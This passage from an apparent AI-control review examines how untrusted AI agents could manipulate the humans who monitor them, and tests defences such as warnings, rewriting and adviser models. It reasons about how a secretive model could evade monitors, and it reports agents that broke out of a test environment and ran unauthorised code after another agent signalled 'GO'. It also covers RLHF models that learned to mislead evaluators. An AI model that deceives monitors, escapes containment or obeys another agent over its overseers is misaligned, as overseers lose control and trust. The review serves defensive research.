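Knowing the persuader's goal did not help people much in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one book to keep from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search engine and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people. People who noticed no promotion scored zero.

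| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without a warning, and with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

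In the fourth version, people knew that the chatbot would promote certain books, and they could see which ones. More than half still chose a sponsored book, and the drop of 5.7 percentage points could have been due to chance.

The warnings may have had little effect because people didn't care much which book they got. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average, and people lost little by accepting a recommendation. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the chosen book, more than 60% of people took the dollar. A monitor has more to lose from a bad decision. But some approvals probably feel as unimportant as choosing a free book, especially late in a long day of routine changes, and a warning might have as little effect on them.

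The last row shows that the chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its intentions. Random choice would lead people to a sponsored book 20% of the time. The open chatbot raised that by about 41 percentage points and the secretive one by about 21, but the secretive chatbot's detection score was about half as high. For an untrusted model that needs only one approval and risks shutdown if a monitor catches it, being harder to detect might well outweigh being less persuasive.

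### Teaching people the whole playbook

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a more thorough course, closer to technique-based prebunking. They used a language model to identify the persuasion techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and grouped the techniques into 13 types. Appeals to authority and emotional appeals each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fear and invented information.

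The researchers then randomly assigned 749 Americans to one of five groups:

- no briefing
- a reminder to consider whether each claim is accurate
- a reminder that a persuasion technique does not make a claim false
- the playbook, which described the 13 types, how common they are and which ones go together, followed by three practice claims with feedback
- the full briefing, which combined the playbook with the reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood

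All participants rated how believable they found 20 claims about recent events, from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones. The main measure was the difference between each person's average ratings of the true and false claims.

The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.15, p = 0.39). If the effect is real, a briefed person had about a 54% chance of doing better than an unbriefed one. A secondary measure was slightly more favourable. The chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one rose from 76% to 80% (p = 0.047).

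The benefit seemed to depend on what people already knew. The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80) on claims about unfamiliar topics, compared with 0.04 (−0.43 to 0.50) on familiar ones. This is encouraging for monitors, who often have to judge unfamiliar code. However, people were asked how familiar each topic was only after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers. An experienced engineer reading an unfamiliar change also knows far more about code in general than a survey participant knows about an obscure news event.

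Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, with average ratings between 5.08 and 5.09. Unlike some of the games in earlier trials, the course did not make people more suspicious of everything. About 15% of those assigned to the playbook or the full briefing dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups, so the people who finished them may have been more motivated than those in the other groups. Even in the full-briefing group, only 4.1% of people's explanations for their ratings of false claims mentioned a technique from the course, compared with 1.3% with no briefing.

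Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models playing the part of survey respondents. The full briefing widened the gap between GPT-4o-mini's belief in true claims and its belief in false ones by 1.29 points, more than five times the estimated effect in people. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the playbook without the reminder, its gap fell from 0.88 to 0.44, because it believed true claims less but did not become more sceptical of false ones. An operator who gives a list of manipulation techniques to an AI that filters or summarises explanations should therefore check whether the list makes the AI reject honest explanations.

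### An attacker who had read the playbook

Unlike most, this study gave the course material to the attacker, GPT-4o. The model wrote 2,000 false claims about 20 events, with five levels of help ranging from a plain request to detailed advice on which techniques occur together. One hundred readers simulated by a language model then rated the claims with and without briefings.

In this contest, the playbook helped the attacker somewhat but helped the defender more. Unbriefed readers gave an average rating of 2.68 to claims from the plain request and 2.94 to the most believable set. The full briefing lowered ratings by an average of 0.60 across all the claims. Fully briefed readers rated the most believable set 0.32 points lower than unbriefed readers had rated the claims from the plain request.

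However, GPT-4o used the playbook to imitate ordinary misinformation, not to beat the defence, so its claims were full of the techniques the briefing teaches readers to notice. An adaptive adversary would use the playbook to decide what to leave out, and would first test its claims on briefed readers, which GPT-4o could not do. The readers also saw only false claims, so their lower ratings could reflect general suspicion.

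The simulated readers are a further weakness, because they responded to the briefing much more strongly than people did. Fan and colleagues also found that simulated targets and people differed in how susceptible they were. In OpenAI's tests, a chatbot asking for money without a cause succeeded with up to 57% of simulated targets, whereas 32.4% of people in Fan and colleagues' control group paid. A defence or an attack that works on simulated monitors could be much weaker with real ones.

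### When nobody knows the model's goal

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could reveal their chatbot's goal because they had written its instructions. An operator usually cannot do this for a misaligned model, because its harmful goal would not appear in its instructions. For example, the agent that reports to the software engineer may have instructions to speed up a login page and explain the changes. A card quoting those instructions would be accurate, but it would make the agent look harmless. AISI's agent had a hacking challenge to solve, and reading a description of the challenge would not have led the maintainer to expect fake identities.

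Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning worked about as well as one that named the side the model would take, but this offers little reassurance about this problem. A chatbot arguing about the minimum wage reveals its side in its first message, so the specific warning only told people what they were about to find out. A monitor can just as easily see that an agent seeks approval, but so does every honest agent with finished work. The monitor needs to know whether the request has a hidden purpose, and none of these warnings could have helped with that.

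The warnings about deliberate persuasion were also true for everyone who received them. In real monitoring, most explanations are honest, so a monitor who discounts all of them loses help with the good outputs. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants lost help in this way when they resisted a chatbot that was right.

An operator could still warn monitors about some motives. If training rewarded the model for passing tests or pleasing reviewers, the operator could tell monitors this and advise them to look for code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The operator could also list especially dangerous goals, such as switching off logs or gaining access to passwords, and pair each with a check. This would be more specific than a general caution and would not require anyone to know the model's actual goals. But it would offer little protection against a goal that is not on the list,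 and no experiment has tested this approach.

Warnings can also tell people what the AI has just done, which doesn't require knowing its goal. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), notices that pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation cut the average shift towards the AI's objective from 15.3 points to 3.3.

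## Experiments that change what people read or add a second AI

Most of the warnings in the previous section left the AI's words unchanged and relied on people to treat them differently. An operator can instead change what people read, for example by replacing a conversation with a written report, rewriting the report in neutral language, or removing the argument. Some of the largest protective effects so far come from experiments in which a second AI reads along and advises the person.

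### Replacing a conversation with a written report

A simple restriction is to let the untrusted model submit a report but not discuss it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much influence this would remove. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Most participants talked to a model for about nine minutes, while some only read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written.

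Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than reading its message did (41% more), and talking to GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points further (52% more). People who only read a message still moved about two thirds as far as people who had a conversation.

Some of the difference may come from the amount of text. The average conversation had seven turns, so a model could write far more than 200 words. A long written report might therefore keep more of the influence than these short messages did.

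A monitor would also lose the chance to ask the agent questions, such as why it changed a particular line of code or what happens when a login fails. A vague answer is sometimes the first sign of a problem. The experiments could not measure this loss because participants had no fault to find.

Hiding information about readers from an AI seems to reduce its influence very little. Giving the models a person's initial view and their reasons for it, or training them on data about people's age and politics, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. No method of personalisation added more than one point. Operators can still easily conceal monitors' identities, but this is unlikely to be a strong defence. The effect of personalisation may be larger for an agent that has learned about an engineer by working with them for months.

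### Why a neutral summary may keep most of the influence

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly varied how the models tried to persuade people. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.60. Models told to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values moved people less than those told only to be persuasive.

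Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models whose developers did the final training.

Suppose an agent's explanation contains 25 claims, roughly as many as one version of GPT-4o made per conversation when told to use facts. A summary that removes flattery and urgency but keeps all 25 claims may leave most of the influence in place. If each claim really adds 0.30 points, a summary that keeps only ten would remove about 4.5 points, but it might omit a detail the engineer needed.

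The 0.30 figure is a correlation, so cutting claims might remove less influence than this. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, limiting an AI's replies to roughly human length and speed cut about 25 claims per conversation and erased its 4.1-point lead over coached debaters. That is about 0.16 points per claim, and the slower replies may have caused some of the drop.

Removing false claims might not make an explanation much less persuasive either. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use fabricated information made its claims slightly less accurate but did not clearly change how persuasive it was (a difference of −0.73 points, p = 0.157). Fact-checking would still stop monitors from acting on falsehoods, but it would not catch a misleading selection of true claims.

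Longer lists of facts may need more checking, though. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

### Rewriting the text before people see it

Few experiments seem to have had a model condense or neutralise persuasive text before people read it. None appears to have measured both how much less persuasive the rewriting makes the text and how much useful information it removes.

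*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) comes closest. In its first study, American conservatives read ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. The researchers had chosen the headlines that a similar group trusted least. Each headline appeared at random either in its original form or as reworded by a language model, which replaced emotive and moralising words but kept the facts. Overall, the researchers found that AI interventions of this kind made people more receptive to news from the other side.

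That result is good for public debate but awkward for monitoring. An engineer who would have questioned an agent's insistence that a change "must go live today" might approve the change after reading a neutral summary of the same explanation. The headline results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, because being open to a headline is different from approving faulty work.

The paper also found that language models overestimated how well the interventions would work. An operator who tests a rewriting tool only on simulated readers could therefore expect too much from it.

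Models can also introduce a slant of their own. When models revised people's essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), they increased positive language by 37–54% and language associated with trust by 17–53%. In an essay about self-driving cars, a model removed the mention of the cars' drawbacks. The changes in emotional language were larger when the models had no expert feedback.

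These models were improving essays, so an explicit instruction to use neutral language and keep every stated risk would probably help. But an operator should check that the tool follows it. If an untrusted agent writes that its change "skips two security checks" and the tool rewrites this as "streamlines security checks", the monitor loses the agent's warning. Keeping the original one click away would let the monitor compare the two versions when something seems unclear.

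### Passing on the recommendation without the argument

A much tighter restriction is to show the reader only the untrusted model's recommendation, without its reasons, which leaves very few possible messages. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI readers instead of people. Six recent models looked for a safe download among malicious websites, chose the best offer from listings that included a scam, and decided which of four code changes safely fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 advised them on each decision and was instructed either to help or to mislead.

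The researchers compared two protections. One was a sentence warning the model that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, kept the argument away from the judgement:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts only the recommended action.
2. A second query, which never sees the advice, rates that action from −1 (defeats the goal) to 1 (achieves it).
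3. A third query sees neither the advice nor the rating and chooses an action independently.
4. A formula decides whether to follow the adviser or the independent choice.

The success rates below come from combining the study's average changes. Without any advice, the models succeeded in about 71% of tasks.

| Protection | Success with misleading advice | Success with helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
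| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

Removing the argument protected the models much better than warning them about it. On the code changes, the warning raised success under misleading advice by 0.8 points, while the harness raised it by 22.5.

The harness removed 17.2 of the 19.9 points that helpful advice had added. With either kind of adviser, the models ended up close to where they would have been with no adviser. These results seem to contradict Robinson and colleagues' description of the harness as largely keeping the benefits of good advice.

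The formula helps explain why. It follows the adviser over the model's own choice only when its trust in the adviser, λ, exceeds the model's usual success rate, τ. Trust starts at 0.5. If the second query gives the action a rating of v, the formula treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability that the adviser is helpful, then moves λ part of the way towards it. With the study's settings, the first update gives

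λ = 0.5 + v|v|/4.

Even a perfect rating of 1 raises trust only to 0.75, so a model that usually succeeds 70% of the time would follow the adviser over its own first choice only if the rating was above about 0.89. The average rating for helpful advice was 0.54.

How much monitors lose under a restriction like this depends on how well they can judge the work unaided. Not reading the agent's explanation matters little to an engineer who can test a change thoroughly, but an engineer who doesn't understand that part of the code loses almost everything an honest agent could have taught them. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since these readers were language models.

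### Filters find open manipulation more easily than subtle manipulation

A filter has to recognise manipulation before it can remove it. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) tested how well several older language models could identify 23 persuasion techniques in artificial examples. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most examples and raises few false alarms.

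The models generally did well with appeals to authority, appeals to fear and patriotic flag-waving, and moderately well with appeals to values and false dilemmas. They often scored below 0.20 on red herrings, which divert attention to something irrelevant, and on attacks on someone's reputation. A filter that found half of the examples and was right in one of every eight alerts would score 0.20. Current models may do better.

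Honest reports use some of these techniques too, so a filter that deleted every appeal to authority or fear could remove a reference to a library's official documentation or a warning that a flaw is exposing passwords. Volkova and colleagues also had models rewrite texts to remove the techniques while keeping the information. But they evaluated the rewritten texts with automated measures of features such as emotion and moral language, so it is unclear whether these texts would protect human readers.

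Two tools built for live conversations show a similar contrast between open and subtle manipulation. *AI Watchdog* used a classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories, to look for five kinds of manipulation. In preliminary tests, the chosen classifier found 93% of the messages meant to be manipulative, and 85% of its alerts were for such messages. Most of these manipulations followed explicit recipes, such as having the chatbot claim a personal memory of the smell of bread.

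*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an attempt to detect manipulation by an agent that chose for itself among 17 tactics. Two researchers labelled 100 of the agent's replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was barely above chance, at 0.010 to 0.106.

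A filter may therefore be most reliable against the manipulation that an alert reader is most likely to notice without help. It could still save a tired monitor from some mistakes, but text that passes the filter may contain subtle manipulation and deserves no extra trust.

### An adviser that comments privately

An adviser model leaves the text intact, so a false alarm does not delete anything. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 120 people, who each talked to an AI in four scenarios. The AI had a hidden goal in two scenarios, chosen at random, and honestly tried to help in the other two. Half of the conditions included an adviser, which read the conversation and could send the person a private note after each of the AI's messages. The adviser could not see the AI's private reasoning or block anything.

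- *File access.* A coding agent helped the person set up a website. The hostile version tried to get access to their entire home folder. The adviser cut its success rate by 39 percentage points.
- *Investment.* The person chose one of three simulated funds to maximise their return. The hostile broker promoted a worse fund that paid it a higher fee. The adviser cut its success rate by 45 points.
- *Board pitch.* The person chose between a safe and a bold business strategy. The hostile AI promoted the bold one, although the data suggested it would probably pay less. The adviser cut its success rate by 38 points.
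- *Hiring.* The person chose between two candidates. The hostile AI argued for the weaker one. The adviser cut its success rate by 19 points, which could have been chance.

Overall, the hostile AI succeeded in 65.4% of cases without the adviser and 30.4% with it. When the assistant was honest, people made the right decision less often with the adviser, by 8.6 percentage points.

In most monitoring, far fewer than half of the conversations would be hostile. If these average effects carried over to 1,000 conversations, 10 of them hostile, the adviser would prevent 3 or 4 harmful decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because some of the lost successes were less serious than others. For example, when people refused an honest agent access to a folder, they usually offered to upload the specific files it needed. In the honest version of the board pitch,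 people with an adviser chose the best option more often than people without one.

The adviser did worst when the decision depended on weighing one advantage against another. In the hiring scenario, it too often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the person. In the file and investment scenarios, it could point to a specific fact or calculation. In one note, it explained that a website project did not need access to the whole home folder, and in another, it told the person to stick to their calculation of the expected return.

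The same difference may exist in code review. An adviser can point to a failed test or an unnecessary permission, which the engineer can check. In a dispute over whether a design will be easy to maintain, the adviser may only be able to say that the agent seems insistent.

Participants rated their trust in the adviser 3.9 out of 5 on average. That much trust would be a problem if a monitor trusted a mistaken note as much as a correct one.

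### Do weaker advisers help?

The adviser that an operator trusts may be less capable than the untrusted model. Wachowiak and colleagues examined this in simulations of 14 scenarios, using language models in place of people. In one scenario, a safety reviewer had to decide whether to approve a new model despite three unresolved test failures.

| Adviser | Success of the hostile AI |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
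| As capable as the simulated person | 13.5% |
| Intermediate | 12.8% |
| As capable as the hostile AI | 10.8% |

Even the weakest advisers provided most of the protection. As before, the protection came with a fall in the success of honest assistants, this time of 14.8 points.

After adjustment for differences between scenarios and models, the hostile AI in the simulations succeeded 32.2% of the time without an adviser and 7.4% with one. Honest assistants succeeded 93.0% of the time without an adviser and 82.3% with one. If every failure of an honest assistant counts as a false alarm, a rough estimate of d-prime rises from 1.94 to 2.37. The advisers therefore made the simulated people better at telling the two kinds of AI apart, as well as more cautious.

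The content of the notes also mattered. Hostile AIs succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the adviser could explain the problem than when it could only report a level of risk. This fits the poor results of general labels and cautions given before a conversation.

These figures are more useful for comparing advisers than for predicting how they would affect real people. In most of the scenarios the two studies shared, simulated people followed the adviser much more closely than real people did. An engineer with strong opinions about some code might ignore a correct note that a simulated engineer would accept.

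### Live alerts compared with prebunking

*AI Watchdog* compared live alerts with prebunking. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot and then researched a presentation about social media. The chatbot was supposed to use manipulation at ten fixed points, each followed by a decision. For example, it enthusiastically described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative.

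The prebunking groups read about the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example. In the live-alert groups, an animated dog barked when the classifier detected manipulation, named the likely type and asked a question to prompt reflection. One group could dismiss the alert, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Each group had 30 people.

| Group | Followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations |
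|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Prebunking, reading only | 60.0% |
| Prebunking with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert differed clearly from no help (p = 0.004). The evidence for prebunking was weaker (p = 0.073 for both versions), but that doesn't establish that live alerts work better. By a rough calculation, the dismissible alert's advantage over reading-only prebunking was 6.3 points, with an interval from about −4 to 17. People also started the tasks straight after the briefing, which favoured prebunking because they had little time to forget it.

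People could also flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a planted message. The dismissible alert changed what people chose without increasing how many messages they flagged. An operator who judged a defence only by how many messages monitors flag could therefore miss a real benefit.

False alarms could make the alerts much less useful in practice. In the dismissible-alert group, the classifier missed an average of 1.27 of the 10 planned manipulations and raised an alert on 4.07 of the 18 ordinary messages. If 10 of every 1,000 messages were manipulative, these rates would produce about 9 correct alerts and 224 false ones. Some of the ordinary messages may have contained unplanned manipulation, but human checks suggest this was rare. A monitor who saw so many false alerts would probably start dismissing alerts without reading them.

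### What near-perfect labels could do

The much larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* came from labels that an operator could not normally obtain. In this experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice about their own lives, such as how to manage their money. The chatbot secretly tried to lead them towards a harmful view, such as greater enthusiasm for high-risk investments.

After the third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels then appeared under its manipulative replies. People could open a reply to see the relevant phrase, the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them and the hidden motive it served. The beliefs of people with labels moved 12 points less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without labels (d = 0.50), so a person with labels had about a 64% chance of moving less than a person without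 them.

The labels were accurate because the chatbot had to choose its tactic and motive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A model that is really working against its operator would not provide such a record. The experiment therefore gives a rough idea of how much near-perfect detection could help. It can't show the harm false alarms would do, since every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot.

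Even with accurate labels, people showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. When they did resist, they disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives. The labels also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics (d = −0.85) more than they lowered people's intention to act on its advice (d = −0.52). A monitor could likewise decide that an agent is untrustworthy and still approve its work.

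### The second AI can be persuaded too

An AI summariser, filter or adviser has to read what the untrusted model writes, and language models can be swayed by arguments. Robinson and colleagues describe a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. After another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

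Their experiments suggest that the models could often recognise a bad recommendation when asked about it directly, but did not reliably make that check before acting. When the researchers asked the models to rate the recommended actions, the average rating was −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Yet misleading advice cut the models' average success from about 71% to 31%.

Older models showed similar weaknesses in conversations about factual questions. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, gave models three rounds of misleading arguments about questions they had answered correctly, and valid arguments about questions they had got wrong. GPT-4o abandoned 51% of its correct answers, which cut its overall accuracy from 56% to 27%. It also corrected 85% of its wrong answers, so it was better at accepting good arguments than at resisting bad ones.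 A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, followed almost any argument it received, abandoning 97% of its correct answers and correcting 99% of its wrong ones.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* that asking models to state their confidence made them give way sooner. An operator might have expected this to make a second AI more careful. Larger models were not always more resistant. One model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave way more often than a version a tenth of its size when asked whether statements were hateful.

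These results are compatible with the success of weak advisers in the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, where the hostile AI was trying to persuade the simulated person and its instructions did not mention the adviser. Those simulations show that a weak model can spot pressure on someone else, but not how well it would resist arguments meant for it.

Training can help some models resist misleading arguments. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of both rejecting misleading arguments and accepting valid corrections. Its accuracy on safety questions after misleading arguments rose from 4% to 77%. Both kinds of example matter because a second AI that rejected every argument would also ignore an honest agent's correction. However, when Huang and colleagues trained models on misleading arguments, GPT-4o-mini became almost completely resistant but the Llama models remained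 easy to persuade.

An operator can also ask the second AI to assess the code and test results before it reads the agent's explanation, then save that first assessment for the monitor. If the second AI changes its assessment after reading the explanation, the monitor can see the change and ask which new fact justified it.

A manipulated adviser probably does less harm than a manipulated summariser, because the engineer still has the full text. But the engineer may take the adviser's silence as a sign that the change is safe.

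## Studies of people judging AI work

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check code for security flaws, describes errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. An engineer makes this kind of error by approving a faulty change because an adviser model raised no warning. Prebunking can do little here because nobody has persuaded the engineer of anything, and catching such errors takes evidence or expertise. An operator choosing a defence therefore needs to know how often arguments sway monitors and how often monitors fail to notice a plausible error.

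### Training a model on human approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model more convincing without making it more correct.

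Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with the model's argument for it. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write tests. The table shows how often each group approved wrong outputs.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
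| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more correct. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs came with no explanation, so evaluators approved nearly half of the faulty ones without reading any argument for them.

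On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and its arguments became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. Hiding the arguments would have protected evaluators from the invented statistics, but also hidden these contradictions.

Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, but RLHF resembles an adaptive adversary in one respect, since it reinforces whatever gets past the reviewer. The models were very small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what a monitor would miss today.

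### The same wrong answer with and without an argument

A reviewer may accept a wrong answer because the argument for it is good, or just because an AI gave it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. In one of its experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then received an AI's advice on five of them. On the fifth, which the students had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, the AI always recommended the wrong answer.

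Some students discussed each question with the AI, while others saw only a one-line message stating which answer was supposedly correct. On the first four questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer on the last question.

| Form of advice | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
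|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message. This is good evidence for limiting how much an AI can communicate to a reviewer who already knows the answer.

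Students who received feedback learned to discount an AI that kept giving wrong answers, while those without feedback relied on it as much as on an accurate one. Feedback is therefore one of the more promising forms of training for monitors. However, an untrusted model could answer honestly until it had something to gain from lying. The top left cell of the table shows a similar case, in which feedback had confirmed the AI's perfect record and two thirds of students then accepted its first wrong answer. An operator who shows monitors an agent's excellent record may make them more likely to accept its first deception.

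Warnings seem to have offered little protection. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the instructions warned students that the AI adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically. On questions they were unsure about, students were no harder to convince of a false answer than of a true one, and an adviser that had already been wrong four times persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for one that had been right each time. Knowledge helped more. When students discussed their first question, which they felt confident about, the AI persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong.

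Students who received feedback noticed when an adviser was unreliable but could not tell why. They rated the AI that was always wrong as about equally likely to be making mistakes and to be misleading them on purpose. A monitor might similarly report an agent's sabotage as an ordinary bug.

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

The students in those experiments could not look anything up. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let people look things up in *Confirmation bias*, a test of scalable oversight, which is the search for ways a weaker judge can reliably evaluate a stronger model. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

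Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each one, participants went through four steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was correct.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also received a list of research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer.
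3. They gave a new estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

People with the research questions got 73% right and people without them got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done just as well by accepting every answer.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after reading it, and again after doing their own research. Many who found no contrary evidence took that as support for the answer. One participant, who had followed all the research questions, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The questions were part of the problem, because experts thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. The research still had some value, since confidence rose more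 when GPT-4 was right than when it was wrong.

An operator who wants monitors to check an agent's claims independently should probably ask them to look for specific evidence that would prove the agent wrong. For example, if the agent claims that a failing test can be ignored, a monitor might run the test on the previous version of the code. If it passes there, the new change probably broke something.

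Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, longer conversations with the chatbot tended to produce fewer correct answers, perhaps because people talked longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This works when people know things that the model does not, but a monitor who knows less than the model about almost everything would end up approving whatever it produces.

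### Asking the model to defend itself

Monitors who doubt an answer may naturally ask the model to justify it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who tried to check GPT-4's work this way. Their task was to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies, which tended to escalate:

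1. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, the model added more statistics and information in its favour.
2. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised greater effort and transparency, but kept its conclusion.
3. If they persisted, it combined claims about its credibility, further logical arguments and attempts to build rapport.

The researchers sorted the tactics into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. In its appeals to credibility, the model described its errors as minor, showed its calculations or blamed the user for not supplying data. Its appeals to logic included precise-looking figures and comparisons that favoured its original conclusion. Its appeals to emotion included echoing the consultants' language, praising their input and using "we" to suggest a partnership.

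A reply that apologises for a small arithmetic mistake but repeats the recommendation that depended on it would make good material for technique-based prebunking. A trainer could show monitors the reply and ask them to find what the apology doesn't address.

The researchers recommend training people to recognise these tactics, checking facts outside the chat, and having separate AI systems criticise the model's output. They also suggest asking the model for neutral, academic replies. Checking facts outside the chat stops the model from answering each objection with another argument, but participants in Recchia and colleagues' study did this and still became more confident in wrong answers. Neutral, academic replies could make a wrong answer more believable if readers associate that style with expertise.

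This study was observational, so it can't establish that pushing back caused the escalation. The consultants who challenged the model most may have been working on the points where its analysis was weakest. We also can't tell from a log of tactics which ones changed anyone's mind. In Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback, the AI was slightly less successful in longer conversations, but that may be because people who are hard to persuade argue for longer.

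Downes, a writer on education technology, notes that the study used GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, the model may sometimes have been defending a reasonable position against a poor objection. The study's size is also unclear from the published summaries. In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) reports 244 consultants, which may include those who never tried to check the model's work.

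### Which kinds of explanation help reviewers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked people who had finished high school to judge an AI's answers to very difficult science and mathematics problems, which most of them could not solve. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers. The d-prime values below are calculated from the acceptance rates.

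| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

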